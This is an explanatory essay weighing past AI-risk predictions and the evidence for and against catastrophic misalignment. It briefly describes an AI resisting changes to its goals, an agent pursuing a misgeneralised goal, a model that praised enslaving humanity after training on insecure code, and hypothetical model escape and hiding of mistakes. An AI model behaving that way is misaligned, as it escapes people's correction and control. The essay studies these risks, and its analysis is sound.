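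The warning was wrong about GPT-2. The model could write a plausible news story, but it also recommended placing sticks over your head to deal with a bear. Headlines made the warning sound more certain than it was, since OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment in how to release such models. The kind of harm OpenAI feared did arrive later. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, although its use to manipulate opinion is not yet widespread. OpenAI should get credit for identifying a real misuse, even several years too soon, if Bar-Hillel gets credit for identifying a real obstacle whose reach he misjudged.

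A false alarm makes the next warning less believable. But a false alarm about one model is weak evidence about later models, just as the failure of the chess programs of 1965 was weak evidence about Deep Blue.

### Did anyone expect machines to misread human values?

Critics often say that language models have refuted an older warning that a powerful machine would take its instructions with disastrous literalness. They argue that a chatbot understands that someone who wants paperclips does not want the Earth turned into them. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that the warning contradicts itself, because the imagined machine is clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that it follows a rule blindly.

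In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine that has the goal of making people happy and puts electrodes in their brains. He adds that the machine may well understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is what they wrote, so it has no reason to do what they meant. This is not a contradiction, since people can also understand rules without following them, as embezzlers do.

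The researcher Matthew Barnett revived the dispute in 2023 with a more careful criticism. He argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky and other early writers on AI risk had thought it extremely hard to give a machine a usable account of what people value, but that GPT-4 came close to providing one on request. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected an intelligent machine to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them.

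Older texts offer support both to people who doubt that AI is dangerous and to people who warn that it is. Bostrom worried that a machine might come to understand human intentions only when it was already powerful enough to resist having its goals changed. Language models count against that fear, because they understood a great deal about human values while developers could still retrain them at will. This is evidence for optimism, and people who warn of danger should acknowledge it.

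A machine's knowledge of human values is not evidence that it will act on them. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned the wrong aim because its training examples fitted two aims equally well, not because anyone had worded an instruction badly. A language model can likewise describe human values accurately and still have learned something else. An example is the model that wrote insecure code and then praised the enslavement of humanity.

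### Evidence that would come too late

The claim that no machine would beat the world chess champion was safe to test, because people could wait for the match and then change their minds. Nobody can safely settle step 5 by waiting, because if humanity permanently lost control, the evidence would come too late to use.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence against the danger of AI. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, as Carlsmith first did, and another puts it at 0.1%, and both spread it evenly over the 48 years from 2022. The first would give four years without a catastrophe a probability of 99.6%, and the second 99.99%, so four such years give almost no reason to prefer one estimate to the other. They are even weaker evidence if the danger depends on machines that nobody has built yet.

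Experiments can help, but Uuk and colleagues describe two limits. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it was already out of date when it appeared in October 2026. The most dangerous abilities may also be impossible to test realistically, because no responsible researcher would let a model try to escape onto the real internet. In that case, the evidence would be weak whether or not the danger is real. But the choice of studies also favors evidence of danger, because Uuk and colleagues chose them partly for their influence, and alarming results attract more attention than reassuring ones.

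Andreessen also objects that claims of existential risk are unfalsifiable and therefore not science. This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that every well-behaved model is hiding its intentions until it can act on them. It does not apply to the whole chain, because researchers can test the early steps. They can measure how long a task a model can finish, and check whether its aims stay the same in a new setting and whether it hides its mistakes. Consistently good results from models known to be capable of cheating should lower one's probability estimates for steps 3 and 4, and people who warn of danger ought to say in advance which results would lower theirs.

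Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question well before 2032. They hope that research can do the same for AI. But the astronomers could use the laws of motion to calculate the asteroid's path years ahead from a few observations. No comparable law lets researchers predict how a model will behave in a position of power from how it behaves in a test.

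Governments have to decide on incomplete evidence, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in useless rules, and if they wait for proof, they may act too late to prevent harm. The choice is easier for measures that would be worthwhile even if the sceptics were right. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose restrictions on releasing models, agree with their opponents on requiring transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete US federal action on any of these.
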